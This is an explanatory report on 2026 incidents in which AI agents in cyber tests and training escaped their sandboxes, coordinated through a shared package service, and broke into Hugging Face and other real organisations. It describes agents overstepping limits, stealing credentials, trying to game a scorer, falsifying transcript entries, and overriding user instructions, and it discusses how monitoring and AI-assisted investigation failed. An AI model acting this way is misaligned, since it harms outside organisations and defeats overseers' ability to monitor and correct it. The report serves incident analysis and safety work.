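In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack during a test on the internal systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. The two main accounts are OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI for the METR investigation.

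The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Each agent gets a program with a flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking to see what the models could do without them. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

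Each agent had its own sandbox without direct internet access, and OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other. But they all got their software packages from one shared internal service. Agents used it to leave each other messages, and exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet. The trouble had started two months earlier:

- 26 May: Agents in training runs reached the internet through the package service. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access.
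- 26 June: Agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the service.
- 27 June: A security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the test and saw that agents were using the service as a message board, but advised that there was no need to stop.
- 4–6 July: The agents used the service so heavily that it failed. Responders discovered the takeover and rebuilt the service, which erased the messages.
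- 7 July: OpenAI resumed its cyber tests.
- 8 July: Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board.
- 10–11 July: An agent found Hugging Face credentials that someone had exposed online, and agents used them to get into the company's servers.
- 13 July: Hugging Face locked the agents out.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. Rebuilding the service also couldn't remove what the research model had learned. OpenAI had trained the model during the weeks when the first message board existed, and copies of the model started a new board within about a day of the restart.

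The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator access across several groups of servers. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets.

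Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI, which had not yet connected the break-in with its own test, asked as a customer whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July, agents attacking OpenAI's research infrastructure set off another alert, and the investigation found credentials that Hugging Face had already identified as stolen. OpenAI thus learned of its agents' attack a week after Hugging Face had stopped it.

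### What the agents wanted

METR counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board, who sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Most of the agents had tasks they couldn't solve. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved.

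Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks, but they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of agents spent several days trying to fool this scorer, which OpenAI had never set up.

METR thinks that most of the agents in the attack wanted to know how the scorer worked. It had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time. About 60 mainly wanted information about the scorer or access to its code, and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. METR had no time to check the classifications in detail and says the two motives were often hard to separate. In an early report in July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the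 agents were looking for the test answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's technical report also describes agents that tried to cheat by finding solutions online.

Keeping the answers somewhere safe can work if the answers are all the agents want. But if they want to understand how people will judge them, they will target any system that might contain a clue, even one unrelated to the test. Some agents hoped that Hugging Face hosted part of the scorer, which it didn't.

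Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. One agent refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to a dataset, and the agent that proposed it dropped the idea. METR's search found between three and six agents that considered alerting people, and none that tried.

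Some agents also deliberately risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could only help the others. Many understood the plan and joined the attack because the others had, whereas in the study by Shen and colleagues, teams lost sight of ethics partly because each agent saw only a piece of the plan. The attack also fits the worry that copies of one model fail together. A developer who watched one of these agents work alone would have learned little about what hundreds of them would do.

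### An investigation that relied on one of the suspects

METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so nobody could read them all. It spent roughly $400,000 in free OpenAI credits on agents that read the transcripts and picked out passages for people to check. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack.

The alignment programmes plan to use this kind of AI-assisted oversight. METR reports that the analysis agents missed data, and that one invented differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, under a label that made it look like routine diagnostics. The analysis agent's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked a second agent to review the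 case, and that agent suggested that the first may have overstated the problem, since the other agents on the board had approved the change.

METR found no case of an analysis agent lying to it, but isn't confident that it would have noticed. It says the investigation would have been infeasible in the time available without AI help. In future investigations, a developer could at least use analysis agents from a different company, so that they aren't copies of the agents being investigated.

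The transcripts were not fully reliable either. Some agents found a way to make the transcript show one command while the computer ran another. METR found such false entries in about 7% of its transcripts, all small and obvious tests. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and METR saw very little reasoning about hiding things from people. OpenAI writes that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This seems to conflict with METR's finding, unless OpenAI means different logs from the transcripts it gave METR. Either way, a developer can't treat a transcript as a complete record if the agent has broken out of its confinement.

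The investigation was also narrow. OpenAI set the dates it covered and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the report notes every removal that mattered to its conclusions. The two organisations agreed on seven questions, six of which closely match ones METR had proposed before. The investigation did not cover the agents' training or the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. According to The Decoder, METR would like a fuller inquiry after such incidents, which would trace the behaviour to particular training runs, examine whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, and test whether the developer's fixes deal with the causes. This could take weeks or months.

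### An assistant that published its own result

Another OpenAI case occurred outside a hacking test and involved a general-purpose model built to work on its own for long periods. The company had given a small number of employees access to it. In one evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a real improvement. It had been told to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. Instead, it followed the competition's instructions to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It got past the sandbox restrictions that should have blocked it and published its work there.

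This case most resembles the work of an alignment research assistant, because the model was doing ordinary machine-learning research. It followed an instruction in a document over a conflicting one from its user, though it didn't steal anything or damage another company's systems. Research agents constantly read documents, many of which contain instructions.

OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other competitors had already seen the method. Six later record submissions cite it, including one from Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was evaluating on the same competition. A training trick for a small model does no harm, but OpenAI could not have taken back a more dangerous result either.

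OpenAI noticed this and other problems because only a few people had access and it was monitoring them. It paused access, built new tests from the incidents, and trained the model to retain its instructions during long sessions, which it had done less well as sessions went on. OpenAI then restored limited access with the session monitor described earlier. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

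Some of the low-severity actions that the monitor missed in OpenAI's replays were not trivial. In one, the model tried to connect to other employees' computers without a good reason. In another, it issued a command to stop every program it was allowed to stop on a shared research system. The severity was low partly because the command happened to time out before it ran.

### Tests that Anthropic had connected to the internet by mistake

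After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cyber test runs for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations across six of those runs, the earliest in April. That is about one run in 23,500, so someone who read 100 transcripts at random would have had less than a 0.5% chance of finding a break-in.

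The tests were capture-the-flag exercises in a simulated network. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security firm that ran the test environment. The barrier that both companies thought they had did not exist, so no barrier failed in these cases. Claude used basic methods. The models had their usual safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic adds for customers.

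In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In every run, it eventually recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two runs, it decided the real company must be part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early on, Claude had reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it then persuaded itself that the environment was fake, partly because the year on the computers was 2026.

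The third model, an internal research version, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later identified the system as unconnected to the exercise, inferred that the system was real, and stopped.

Anthropic calls these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This is fair to the extent that people had given the models false information about where they were. It's less convincing for Opus 4.7, which worked out the truth and carried on. Anthropic is cautiously encouraged that its newest model behaved best but, as it acknowledges, three models in three different situations can't establish a trend. Telling a model it's in a simulation can also make a set-up mistake more dangerous, because the model then has a reason to explain away evidence that its targets are real.

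The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed the break-ins. Anthropic plans to monitor test transcripts continuously, check its vendors' environments more rigorously, and give METR access to all the transcripts for an independent review. It disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

The UK AI Security Institute has reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs of its own cyber testing. Anthropic's much lower figure of six in 141,006 isn't directly comparable, because it counts only runs in which Claude broke into a real organisation. METR says agents from companies other than OpenAI have also set up improvised message boards, so the behaviour isn't limited to one model.

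### From hacking tests to research assistants

The agents that broke into outside organisations in the Hugging Face and Anthropic cases were taking hacking tests with the usual safeguards off. An assistant that looks for bugs or trains small models to be honest isn't told to break into anything. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI also found that the safeguards in its products, a standard prompt and software, made agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside the test.

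If that reduction had applied in July, there would have been about seven attackers instead of 700. Seven may still be enough, because a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials and, a day later, the first way to extract data from the company's servers. Hundreds of others followed. A smaller group might have found nothing, since the agents relied on each other's work, but a developer shouldn't count on this.

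The behaviour also began in ordinary work. The first agent OpenAI describes trying to break out through the package service, on 8 May, was filling in a spreadsheet and couldn't open some linked files. The agent that left the first request on the message board needed a missing file from a protein database. OpenAI found other cases when it reviewed its training records. In one, an agent that had to recreate a program without seeing the original found a way to read it, copied it exactly and was rewarded. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time. The site didn't allow this, so the agent took control of the computer, changed the time that way and was also rewarded.

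OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. A research agent trained in the same way would do the same probing during alignment work, even if nobody asked it to hack anything.

Alignment research would also create many opportunities for confinement failures. Agents work for days, often share a forum, and can't know in advance whether their question has an answer. One remedy is to reward agents for showing that a task is impossible, so that they have an acceptable way to stop. But one agent in Kirgis and colleagues' study claimed without good grounds that its task was impossible. Someone would have to check such claims, and for research questions this can be as hard as checking a solution.

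Better monitoring is the other obvious remedy. OpenAI says the system it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but it is easier to design a monitor that catches an attack after studying that attack. Also, on 27 June a tool raised an alert and staff found the message board, but they let the test continue. OpenAI now requires staff to pause the activity after a serious alert unless they can quickly rule the alert out, which addresses that mistake more directly than a better detector would.

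### Halted tests, paused training and a shelved model

The failures first disrupted safety testing. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym entirely on 20 July and didn't automatically allow lower-risk cyber tests to restart. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. Developers use these tests to decide what safeguards a model needs, so they knew less about the models they were building while the tests were stopped.

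OpenAI also drew people from across the company into the response. By 25 July, it had stopped all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it, and had moved the weights into restricted storage. This was sensible, but it limited alignment research. METR couldn't question the main model in the attack, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either. They could read what the model had done, but they couldn't run experiments to find out what it would have done with a different prompt, fewer AIs working alongside it, or a task it could solve.

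The pauses then spread to other models. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary, says that Anthropic temporarily halted AI training and reorganised. Anthropic's own August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, describes a narrower pause, lasting several weeks, in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments.

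These measures didn't prevent another failure. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools until it was confident it had additional safeguards in place. The pause would have covered any research agent running on those models. By November, OpenAI had agreed to let METR examine its largest reinforcement learning run, which suggests that training on that scale had resumed or soon would.

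OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Unlike with the Hugging Face attack, the company found this problem early enough to act before the release.
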